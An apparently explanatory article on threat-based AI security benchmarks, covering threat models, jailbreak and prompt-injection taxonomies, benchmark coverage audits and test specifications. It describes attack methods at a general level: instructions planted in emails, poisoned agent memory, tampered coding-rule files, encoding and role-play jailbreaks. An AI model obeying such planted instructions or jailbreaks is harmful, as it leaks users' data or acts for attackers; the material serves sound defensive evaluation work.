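# Benchmarks built from a threat taxonomy, and how they differ from capability benchmarks

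## What makes a benchmark threat-based

A threat-based benchmark is a standardised test of an AI system whose items come from a published list of threats and represent an attacker's moves. The more familiar capability benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks to measure how well a system does something useful, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing code. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is a typical threat-based example from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. It disguised 264 plainly harmful requests with known techniques for getting round a language model's safeguards, and counted how often eight models produced content that broke a written safety standard.

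Threat-based and capability benchmarks take their items from different sources, so their scores are percentages of different things. Readers can easily mistake one kind of score for the other because both are percentages.

### From tasks to a score

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, adds a third part, the phenomenon, which is what the score is supposed to represent. In its example, GSM8K, the items are word problems from school mathematics, the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A benchmark's overall score is usually the share of items that the system gets right.

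Suppose a developer builds an email assistant, a language model that can read an inbox, answer questions about it and send messages. A capability benchmark for it might contain 500 sample inboxes, each with a request to summarise the latest messages, and a rule for deciding whether a summary is good enough. If the assistant passes on 470 of them, it scores 94%.

That figure could measure two different things, which NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, names separately. Benchmark accuracy is performance on only these 500 inboxes. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar inboxes, which is what a buyer usually wants to know. Its margin of error is larger because a different 500 inboxes would have given a different score. Estimating generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy requires a fair sample, but Bean and colleagues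 found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed drew any items at random from a defined space of tasks.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) takes the objection further, arguing that no collection of items can stand for something as wide as "language understanding" because any finite test is specific to its items and setting. Desai and colleagues found some support for this when they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks named for different capabilities often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks named for the same one. An average over tasks does reflect some kind of ability, but perhaps not the particular one the benchmark is named for.

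A usage-drawn benchmark ties the average to something concrete by sampling its items from what ordinary users ask, or by making them resemble it. For the email assistant, the developer would collect requests that people type, including the vague and misspelled ones, and the score would then estimate how often users get a bad answer. In Bean and colleagues' review, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while about a third used partly real ones, such as shopping errands that researchers collected from real people and ran on a mock website.

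### Adding an attacker

The user again asks for a summary of the inbox, but this time one message comes from a stranger and contains text telling the assistant to send a confirmation to a certain address. The assistant should summarise that message without obeying it. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, because the instructions reach the model through material it reads rather than from its user.

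*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) turned this situation into a public contest. At the easiest level, a simulated user asked for a summary of the two most recent emails, the second of which a contestant had written. The contestant succeeded if the email got past the defence in use and the assistant then called its email-sending tool with the right address and text.

A threat is a way in which someone could cause harm, such as a stranger planting instructions in an email. To turn a threat into a test, the benchmark's designers must also specify what the stranger knows and how hard they try. They do this with a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the contest, for example, the attacker wanted to trigger one specific tool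 call. They could send one email at a time but could not change the user's request, the model or the rest of the inbox. They knew how the defence worked, but not the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the tool's exact name. They never saw the assistant's reply, but they did learn which stages of the attack each email had completed, and there was no penalty for failed attempts.

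Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of security without a threat model is either trivially easy or impossible to falsify. If the attacker may do anything, including rewrite the model's weights, then every email assistant is insecure, but if the developer may rule out an attack after it succeeds, no email assistant ever counts as insecure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, likewise points out that an attack success rate is meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates from different threat models cannot be compared.

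A threat taxonomy is a published classification of threats, with rules for placing each case in a category. The taxonomy determines what to test, and the threat model determines the conditions of each test. Maple and colleagues distinguish hazards from attacks, which many taxonomies conflate. A hazard is a category of harmful outcome, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy. An attack is the method an adversary uses to try to cause that outcome, such as role-play or an encoded request. At the hardest level of the email contest, the attacker had to plant an instruction that would extract a profit forecast from another message in the inbox. The leaked forecast is the hazard, and the planted instruction is the attack. The same instruction could have targeted the user's calendar, and the same forecast could have leaked in response to a direct request.

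A list of hazards is not enough to make a benchmark threat-based. The AILuminate safety benchmark, also from MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts per language across twelve hazard categories, and it sends them undisguised. Maple and colleagues call this safety evaluation. For what they call jailbreak evaluation, they take a seed prompt, which is the plain harmful request, and transform it as an attacker would. Both kinds of test are called safety benchmarks, which may partly explain why Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks claiming to measure the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently.

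An attack reaches an assistant while it is doing legitimate work, so one run can produce two results. If the assistant writes a faultless summary but also sends the confirmation the attacker wanted, it passes the user's task and fails to resist the attack. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how benchmarks for agents (models that act through tools) came to separate the user's legitimate task from the attacker's objective. A recent benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), reports attack success for each threat category alongside the models' performance on the user's tasks with and without an attack.

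### Why sampling cannot replace the attacker

Even a large benchmark drawn from ordinary usage would probably miss the planted email, for reasons Carlini and colleagues explain. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so in practice the system looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker does not draw inputs at random and only has to find one that makes the system fail.

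The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the correct answer, $f$ the system and $L$ a measure of how wrong its output is. An ordinary benchmark estimates the average error, $\mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)]$. For attacks on classifiers, Carlini and colleagues give instead

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the altered input $x'$ lies from the original and $\epsilon$ is the largest change that the threat model allows. The attacker picks the worst permitted version of each input, and only then does anyone take an average. For the email assistant, the permitted versions are all the inboxes that contain one extra message of the attacker's choosing. Nobody can try every possible message. A benchmark has to put a finite number of attempts in place of the maximum, and so, leaving errors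 of judging aside, the failure rate it finds on those inboxes is a floor under the true worst case. A stronger attacker raises the floor.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Dataset designers also use "adversarial" in a sense that has little to do with security. When the standard tests of language understanding were becoming too easy for models, researchers wanted harder ones, and an obvious way to make them was to keep the items that current models got wrong.

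*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) did this with people. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. A paid writer saw a passage and a target label, then wrote statements until the model chose the wrong label or the writer ran out of tries (five in the first round). Other people checked that the writer's label was right. Only verified examples that had fooled the model could enter the test set, so the model used in the first round scored zero on that round's test by design. That score is very little evidence of how well the model reads. The same model scored 91.3% on SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, and a different model with the same training data scored 47.6% on the first-round test.

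A program can also choose the examples, which is called adversarial filtering. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied it to four existing datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They removed the examples that simple classifiers, built on a chosen model's internal representations, could already predict. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with a strong model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filtering model, and models that shared a base with the filter did especially badly, which is a problem in a test meant to compare models.

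In the email example, a designer working this way would keep the inboxes that today's assistants summarise badly, such as those with long threads, sarcasm or two colleagues with the same first name. Nobody in those inboxes is trying to harm the user. A benchmark that is "adversarial" in the security sense includes an item because it represents something an attacker would do, even if every current model resists it.

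The vocabulary does overlap. Nie and colleagues compare their writer to a "white hat" hacker, and their writers had a goal, some knowledge of the model (they saw its probabilities) and a limit on tries, which together resemble a threat model. But these conditions describe how the researchers collected data, not who might attack a deployed system. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, a platform that collects model-fooling examples in the same way, say that they care more about the worst case than the average, but give measuring progress as their main motive. Their hate speech detection task shows what a threat model would add. Annotators tried to trick the classifier into any wrong answer. A person who wants to post abuse cares only about getting hateful text past the classifier, so a benchmark designed with that person in mind would count those errors separately from harmless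 text labeled as hateful.

People still mix the two senses. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, reasonably argues for treating resistance to attack as a separate trait from accuracy, but cites adversarial filtering as evidence that the two traits diverge. The work it cites filtered multiple-choice questions about common sense and involved no attacker.

### From ciphers to language models

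People tested systems by trying to break them long before machine learning. Carlini and colleagues trace one ground rule of this practice, that the attacker knows how the defence works, to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. An early example in machine learning was spam filtering, where senders rewrote their messages to get through. From about 2013, researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and called such images adversarial examples. Dozens of defences followed, and most failed quickly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrates attacks on seven defences and calls for precise threat models, which would state whether the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and training data and whether they can query it.

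For image classifiers, the attacker's goal and limits were easy to state. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form, in which the attacker wants a wrong label and may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Neither part carries over to language models. The goal became "harmful" output, which has no formal definition. Images needed a limit because the correct label depends on the input, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. A language model should not produce harmful output for any input, so the attacker may write anything. As the paper notes, a model that repeats a harmful sentence on request has then technically produced harmful text, but this reveals no new weakness.

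The email contest avoids half of the problem. Its goal is a tool call that a program can check, so success is clearly defined, although the attacker can still write any email. Where the goal is harmful text, designers have to choose the limits themselves. Maple and colleagues allow one text prompt, no access to the model's internals, and techniques from a published taxonomy with eight categories. The taxonomy restricts attacks as the pixel limit did, but more weakly, since a real attacker can invent a technique that is not on the list.

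Testers increasingly treat adversarial probing as separate work. The best-practice document on evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, leaves it out of scope. A threat-based score is an unusual average because it doesn't weight hazards by how often people ask about them. Maple and colleagues use 24 seed prompts for each of eleven hazards, so defamation counts as much as indiscriminate weapons.

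| | Capability benchmark | Usage-drawn benchmark | Threat-based benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of items | Tasks that designers choose to represent an ability | Requests from ordinary users, or close imitations | Categories of a declared threat taxonomy, turned into an attacker's moves |
| Email example | Summarise a sample inbox | Answer a request that a real user typed | Summarise an inbox in which a stranger has planted instructions |
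| What a failure means | The system did not manage the task | Users can expect to meet this error in normal use | This attacker, under these conditions, got what they wanted |
| What the score averages over | Tasks, usually with equal weight | Requests, roughly as often as people make them | Attack goals or attempts, in proportions that the designers set |

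## How threat taxonomies are built and what they leave out

A taxonomy can classify one attack in at least five ways. When the stranger's email tricks an assistant into leaking a profit forecast, the harm is a breach of privacy. The mechanism, or how the text gets past the model's safeguards, is an instruction that looks like ordinary content. The point of entry is a message in the inbox, the attacker's objective is to obtain the forecast, and the attacker is an outsider who needs only an email account.

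Designers choose among these according to who will use the list, and the best-known public lists differ in their approach. The OWASP list for agentic applications, from a software-security foundation, names ten risks, such as an attacker redirecting an agent's goal or misusing its tools. NIST AI 100-2 sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of a system's life when they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. MITRE ATLAS, from a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that ATLAS and ATT&CK, the older catalogue it extends, record behaviour that people have already observed.

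Taxonomies that classify threats by outcome help an organisation keep track of its risks, but they are hard to turn into tests. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) include the NIST and OWASP frameworks in this group and find the categories too coarse. For example, one prompt may hide a harmful request in a cipher and another may present it as role-play. If both failures are labelled "policy evasion", the developer cannot tell from the label which defence to repair.

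For this reason, many benchmarks cross two classifications. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark combines eleven hazards with eight categories of mechanism, which gives 88 combinations. A failure then shows both the kind of harm and the mechanism behind it. But there is little evidence for each combination, because each hazard has only 24 seed prompts and so each combination can be tested with at most 24 different requests.

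### One attack, one leaf

MLCommons built the mechanism half of that grid first, as version 0.7, which was a taxonomy rather than a benchmark. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues began by deciding to define every category by how the attacker changes a single prompt to get past the safeguards. They then searched research databases, code repositories and practitioners' lists for attacks made public between 2015 and 2025. They classified reusable techniques rather than individual prompts, so a hundred prompts from one template counted once.

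Next they drafted a tree from existing knowledge and tried to place every collected attack on it. If an attack fitted two branches, or none, the tree had a fault. They tightened the definitions first, split or merged branches only if that failed, and then sorted every attack again. They stopped when a full round changed nothing, every leaf had at least one real example, and every attack had exactly one place. The tree also had to stay small enough for practitioners to use.

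The finished tree has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves.

| Family | What the attacker does | Main division within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Rewords or misspells a request but keeps its meaning | Manual edits to one prompt, or changes designed to work on many |
| Encoding abuse | Hides the request in another representation, such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits | Character tricks, or wrappers such as a structured data format |
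| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to set its rules aside | Direct overrides, or role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | Arranges the parts of a prompt so that the harmful request is harder to recognise | Harmless context around the request, or fragments for the model to reassemble |

Under perturbation, for example, the leaves for manual edits are changes to individual characters, such as swapped letters or odd spacing, and changes to words and phrases. The leaves for reusable changes are trigger strings, which a search program finds by trial and error, and paraphrases that work across many requests.

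An attack goes in the leaf of the tree that matches its dominant mechanism. For example, someone might ask a model to play a chemist in a novel and also misspell the name of a chemical. If the role-play gets the request through and the misspelling adds little, the attack belongs with the overt carriers. If neither clearly dominates, the attack has no place in the tree, and Maple and colleagues leave such combinations to later versions.

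The rule prevents double counting. If one prompt could fit two categories, coverage would look wider than it was, and the success rate for each category would depend on who did the labelling. But attackers can combine techniques, so the rule excludes some realistic attacks for the sake of consistent labels. It is also harder to apply than it sounds, because Maple and colleagues want labellers to decide from the prompt alone, yet which technique gets the request through may depend on the model. In the chemist example, the answer would reverse for a model with a weak spelling filter and strong resistance to role-play.

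They compared their tree with earlier prompt-attack taxonomies and found that none of the earlier ones meets all six of their requirements, which include the one-leaf rule and runnable examples for every category. This is weak evidence that the new tree is better in general, because they wrote the requirements for this job.

The tree also leaves out tampering with training data, flaws in the surrounding software, attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, and instructions planted in material the model reads, such as the stranger's email.

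Even within that scope, coverage depends on whether one counts categories or leaves. Version 1.0 of the benchmark implements 12 attacks, with at least one in each of the eight categories. Each attack occupies one leaf, so they cover at most 12 of the 17 leaves. Maple and colleagues dropped one attack from the scored results because their automated judging could not handle it, so the scored results cover at most 11.

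### Entry point and objective

A threat taxonomy for agents needs a category for attacks that arrive in material the agent reads, such as an email. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, built one for b3, a benchmark that compares the language models inside agents. They first sort attacks by how they arrive. In a direct attack, the attacker writes to the model, which treats them as its user. In an indirect attack, the attacker's text is in something the model reads, such as a web page, document or tool description.

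The second question is what the attacker wants. There are six objectives:

- data exfiltration, which means getting private information out
- content injection, such as a phishing link in the answer
- manipulation of the agent's decisions or behaviour
- denial of service
- compromise of the system or its tools
- bypass of the content policy, the rules on what the model may produce

Two vectors and six objectives make twelve pairs. To classify a threat, the designers freeze the agent at the moment the model receives its input. This "threat snapshot" records everything the model would see, where the attacker can insert text, and what counts as a successful attack. In one example, an attacker alters a file of coding rules so that a programming assistant adds a malicious package to its code. The vector is indirect because the attacker never prompts the assistant directly, and the objective is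 to get the package into the program.

Bazinska and colleagues also classify each threat by which function of the model the attack disrupts. The six task types are direct and indirect override of instructions, direct and indirect triggering of tools, direct extraction of the model's context, and denial of service. The vector and objective are useful for protecting a particular agent, while the task types are useful for choosing between models, since developers may train a model to handle tool calls differently from ordinary text.

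The scheme is described as exhaustive. For the two vectors this is true almost by definition, because an attacker either addresses the model as its user or reaches it some other way. The claim is weaker for the six objectives, because nothing in their definitions rules out a seventh. The benchmark also covers less than the scheme does. Each of its ten applications tests one vector and one objective, so at least two of the twelve possible pairs are untested, although some pairs may make little sense for a real agent.

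Each snapshot in b3 covers a single step. Bazinska and colleagues argue that longer attacks can be broken down into chains of snapshots, because a model receives its full context again at every call. That description seems right, but testing each snapshot separately would not show how often an attacker completes the whole chain, particularly if success at one step changes the odds at the next.

### A matrix from 932 papers

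The third taxonomy starts from the research literature. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list the attacks in 932 papers on language model security from a public database. They counted only attacks on a running model, not tampering with its training. The list had 6,366 mentions, many of them duplicates, since researchers often rename each other's techniques. One attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appeared under 29 names across 376 papers. Merging the duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks.

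The researchers designed the tree of 507 leaves themselves, and a language model then placed most of the attacks in it. Of these leaves, 401 contain an attack from the papers. They added the other 106 from the wider security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do. One of these covers instructions planted in a calendar invitation.

Iyer and colleagues then arranged the same leaves in a matrix with four rows for the attacker's target and six columns for the technique. The rows come from STRIDE, a checklist software engineers use to identify threats. It stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering something without permission), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have).

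Four of the six STRIDE categories became rows in the matrix. Tampering became bypassing a model's safety training, and elevation of privilege became hijacking systems and tools. Information disclosure and denial of service kept roughly their old meanings. Iyer and colleagues drop spoofing and repudiation because, in their view, neither applies to attacks on a running model. That is debatable for agents. A planted email that carries the name of the user's manager is spoofing in the everyday sense, but the matrix can classify it only by its target and technique.

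Each column stands for the defence that the attack gets around:

- *Instructional* attacks would fail against a model that always respected the priority of its instructions.
- *Persuasion* would fail against safety training that resisted social manipulation.
- *Obfuscation* would fail against a model that could decode every disguise.
- *Cross-modal* attacks use images or sound, and would fail if safety measures worked equally well for every kind of input.
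- *Indirect injection* would fail against a model that reliably separated its users' instructions from outside data.
- *Model internals* covers attacks on the workings of the model, which need defences in its architecture.

Borderline cases need further rules. An attack belongs in the safety row if it succeeds when the model writes harmful text, such as the source code of a virus, and in the hijacking row if it succeeds when the model takes an action, such as running that code. GCG raises a different problem because it is a search program that produces attacks. The tree lists it as a method of generating attacks, while the matrix classifies the attacks themselves. They are strings of odd-looking text that get past input filters, so they go under safety bypass and obfuscation.

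Human reviewers checked 200 of the language model's placements and judged 92.0% correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 87.4% to 95.0%. Two experts also classified 115 attacks independently. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.70 for the exact leaf and 0.84 for the matrix cell.

The accuracy figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. One expert accepted about 92% of the placements and the other only 72%, mostly because the second wanted a more specific leaf in the same part of the tree. Such disagreements matter less for the matrix, whose cells are much broader. But some cells are hard to tell apart. The experts chose different cells for 6 of 15 attacks that disclose information.

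### Lists from law and lists of attackers

Designers can also borrow categories from outside computer science. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, a benchmark of 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, compared existing lists of harms and then tied their own categories to US and international law. The prompts fall into three domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
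- political violence and terrorism
- criminal and financial activities

The domains have ten subcategories in total. The legal basis for including chemical weapons, for example, is a section of the US criminal code and the Chemical Weapons Convention. For organised crime, it is the US racketeering statute and a United Nations convention.

Basing the categories on laws and treaties gives them an authority that a research team's own list lacks, since legislatures and treaty bodies have already decided that the conduct is serious. Knight and colleagues point out that this does not make a model's answer illegal. They also allow a prompt to carry several subcategory labels, whereas the MLCommons tree allows only one. Multiple labels suit a request about financing a terrorist group, which involves both money and violence, but they make totals harder to compare.

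The categories are uneven in size. Terrorism has 87 prompts and illegal weapons has nine, so a single answer can change the failure rate for illegal weapons by 11 percentage points. Knight and colleagues left out offensive cyber operations, partly because they found it hard to set objective risk thresholds for automatic judging, so the omission does not indicate that the threat is unlikely.

Zhang's taxonomy classifies attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Each attribute has several tiers. Evaluators are meant to state their assumptions about the attacker before a test, much as medical researchers register the analysis plan for a trial before they see the data.

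In one of Zhang's examples, from February 2026, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. How worrying this is depends on what such a programme already has. A list of attackers is not enough to produce test prompts, but it adds information about the attacker that lists of harms and mechanisms leave out of the threat model.

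### Which cells have a benchmark

Iyer and colleagues used the matrix, which was built partly to find gaps, to audit three well-known benchmarks. HarmBench tests 18 methods of getting harmful output from a model. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which a tool returns text with planted instructions, and AgentDojo has 629 similar cases in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The table shows how many taxonomy leaves each cell contains and which benchmarks test that cell.

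| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78, HarmBench (partial) | 108, HarmBench | 125, HarmBench | 53, HarmBench (partial) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 13 |
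| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Iyer and colleagues say that the three have no cell in common, but their own mapping puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, and only HarmBench shares no cell with the other two. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no new cells.

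The researchers read each benchmark's documentation, matched every attack method to a leaf and looked up that leaf's cell. A cell counted as fully covered if the benchmark had at least five methods there or a dedicated set of tests, and as partly covered if it had one to four methods. The agent benchmarks did not match individual leaves, so the researchers placed them directly by mechanism and goal.

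That shortcut may explain why the table's cell for exfiltration through indirect injection contains no leaves. Iyer and colleagues describe the empty cell as a gap in the literature, but two benchmarks test such attacks, and the email contest also asked attackers to leak a profit forecast this way. The sorting may have put these attacks in the hijacking row, since the agent usually has to use a tool to send the data out.

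HarmBench's partial rating in the instructional column looks generous. It rests on three methods, one of which sends the harmful request unchanged, which is a seed prompt and hardly an attack. Without the two partial cells, coverage falls to 4 of 24.

Weighting every cell equally treats obfuscation aimed at safety training, which has 125 leaves, the same as obfuscation aimed at disrupting a service, which has one. If every leaf counts equally instead, the covered cells contain about 80% of the taxonomy. Iyer and colleagues reject weighting by leaves because the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have published, and a neglected threat may still be serious. They are right about this, but weighting cells equally does not measure seriousness either.

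The percentage also depends on how finely the designers divided the matrix. If the six columns were merged, the same benchmarks would cover three of four targets, or 75%. If the rows were merged, they would cover five of six techniques. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that merging cells would raise the figure. Regrouping within the rows or within the columns would not change the finding that no benchmark in the audit tests service disruption or attacks on model internals.

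The two omissions, attacks on internals and service disruption, have different causes. Attacks on internals often need access to the model's weights, which a test that only sends prompts doesn't have. Service disruption needs different measurements, because a judge looking for harmful text would miss attacks like OverThink. Iyer and colleagues cite this attack, which made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) while their answers stayed correct.

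To be useful to a buyer, the count would have to weight each cell by how likely and how damaging the threat is for the buyer's system. Tool hijacking poses little risk to a chatbot without tools, for example, while a company that pays for every token may care a great deal about service disruption. No general audit can supply those weights, so the list of empty cells is more useful than the 25% figure.

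### Attacks that take weeks

The matrix does not include time. Suppose the stranger's email contains no immediate request but leads the assistant to save a note in its long-term memory that a supplier's bank details have changed. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to pay that supplier. A benchmark that resets the assistant after every test would miss the attack.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, added time as a dimension. The survey sorts 116 papers by seven layers of an agent's design and four timescales: a single model call, one session, several sessions, and threats that lie dormant or develop as slow drift. None of the ten agent benchmarks that Chu examined tests the last two timescales, so nobody can use them to check whether a defence against poisoned memory works. One attack in the survey, MINJA, planted false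 memories through ordinary queries with 98.2% success.

This finding rests on Chu's own sorting of the papers, which no second person checked. One of the ten benchmarks, AgentBench, measures ordinary task completion and has no attacker, so the real count is nine. The survey also describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark outside the ten, and files it under dormant threats. BackdoorLLM covers eight ways of hiding a dormant trigger in a language model, so the gap is in benchmarks for agents rather than in tests of the underlying models.

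A much wider review suggests that most safety benchmarks test risks their designers already understand. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by whether people were aware of the risk and how well they understood it. Of these, 170 (81%) test only predefined risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk. Five test problems that researchers elsewhere have documented but safety testers rarely consider, and two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

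The 81% figure covers more than threat-based benchmarks, because it includes tests of bias and other harms that involve no attacker. Tests of known risks are also useful, since developers need to know whether last year's attack still works. The more troubling finding is that only 34% of the benchmarks specify which risks they address, so readers of the rest have to guess what a good score covers.

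### Threats that nobody has listed

A threat taxonomy cannot include threats that nobody has thought of, and attackers have every reason to look for them. A developer could train a model until it passed every test based on the taxonomy and still have no protection against a new kind of attack. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that systems optimised for expected risks often remain vulnerable to unexpected ones.

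How much this matters depends on how often new attacks fall outside the existing categories. In the corpus that Iyer and colleagues assembled, papers presented the attack as new in about 20% of the attack mentions from the first half of 2026. But the 2,360 attacks that the team matched to the taxonomy fit into 401 leaves, about six per leaf, so most new attacks seem to be variants of a known kind.

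Some leaves are very broad, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. Sixty leaves each hold ten or more distinct techniques, and the one for altered images holds 126. A new attack can easily belong to an existing leaf without resembling any of the tests in it.

One reply to the objection is that a declared list makes omissions visible. The matrix showed at once that service disruption had no benchmark, a gap nobody could have identified from an unsorted collection of prompts. Crossing two classifications can also produce categories for attacks that nobody has published. Iyer and colleagues judged three of their five empty cells to be coherent threats, including one in which an attacker steers an agent's choice of tools by altering the model's internal activity. But a grid can only suggest combinations of its own rows and columns, so this one would not have suggested the attack in which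 a poisoned memory stays dormant for three weeks.

Designers can also extend the list. Under the MLCommons procedure, they describe what is new about an attack that fits no leaf, look for other attacks that use the same trick, and add a trial branch. The branch stays only if it helps explain the collection of attacks. Existing categories keep their meaning, so older results remain comparable. MLCommons says it will review the taxonomy periodically. Looking for similar attacks helps designers avoid adding a branch for every unusual attack, but it could also delay adding one for the first attack of a new kind. A separate rule lets the group consider a technique sooner if it gets wide press coverage or spreads quickly among practitioners.

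Open-ended red teaming, in which people look for failures without a fixed script, can supply new entries for a threat taxonomy. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks accept validated attacks from outsiders, credit the contributors and add the attacks in numbered versions. How much this broadens the taxonomy depends on what contributors are allowed to attack. The b3 benchmark drew on 194,331 distinct attacks from a public game, but all the players worked on ten applications the designers had chosen. Players could invent new ways to reach the listed objectives but could not add their own objectives.

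## From a threat category to a working test

A threat category such as "content injection through a document" is too general to run as a test. Someone has to choose the document, the assistant and the user's request, decide how many attacks to try, and define what counts as a failure. A test specification records these choices before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them later to suit the results.

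### What the specification must fix

Stanford AIMS Lab defines a "red-team test specification" as a document with four parts: a taxonomy of attacks, a minimum number of items for each category, a target spread of difficulty within each category, and a rubric for judging failures. The idea comes from educational testing. The lab argues that without this document, nobody knows how much of the attack surface a test covered or whether its items were hard enough to challenge a robust model.

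The four parts leave out most of the threat model. They don't cover what the attacker can see or change, or where the attacker's text enters the system. Elsewhere the chapter defines a threat model with conditions on the attack, such as whether it may take several turns, and it warns that a good evaluation needs harmless items too. But neither is part of the specification, so two teams could fill in the same four parts and run very different tests. A fuller version for the email assistant might look like this:

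| What to fix | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Scope | Instructions planted in incoming email, but not stolen passwords or tampering with the model |
| Items per category | At least 24 for each attacker objective |
| Difficulty | Some attacks that most assistants resist, some that most fall for, and some in between |
| Attacker's access | Can send one email, but cannot read the inbox or the system prompt |
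| Point of insertion | The body of the second most recent message |
| Success criterion | The assistant calls its sending tool with the attacker's address and text |
| Benign controls | The same inbox with an ordinary email in place of the attacker's |

A statement of scope should list what the designers left out, so that readers know which threats a good score is no evidence about. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a user's files, excludes several, including poisoned training data, attacks on the model's provider and groups of colluding agents. Giving reasons for exclusions also helps. Maple and colleagues dropped one of the twelve hazards in the underlying safety standard, specialised advice on subjects such as law and medicine, because the standard lets a model answer such questions fully if it adds a disclaimer, which an attacker using a jailbreak will ignore.

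A minimum number of items per category matters because a clean result on only a few items is weak evidence. Suppose a system resists all five attacks in a category. If the five were a random sample of similar attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence bound). With 24 attacks and no failures, the bound falls to about 12%. Many benchmarks have categories with only about five attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which pits attacking programs against defending ones, has 21 scenarios in five threat classes, but eleven are indirect injections and two classes have one scenario each.

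Adding variants of the same attack does not solve this. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' long-term memory, varies the surface form of 900 prototypes to produce 12,760 candidate cases. It does not count these as independent tasks, and it caps how many cases each family of related prototypes can contribute. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about prompt injection. It classifies the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the planted text and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Even pooled, the nine benchmarks had no test for 13% of the possible pairs of categories.

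Difficulty targets are easiest to understand through the formula that Stanford AIMS Lab borrows from exam design. The probability that a model resists an attack is

$$P(\text{resist}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha(\theta-\beta)\right)}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's robustness, $\beta$ is the strength of the attack, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the attack separates strong models from weak ones. Take $\alpha = 2$. A model whose robustness equals the attack's strength resists half the time. A model one unit more robust resists 88% of the time, and models two and three units more robust resist 98% and 99.8% of the time. The attack easily separates the first two models but barely separates the last two, so comparing very robust models takes stronger attacks.

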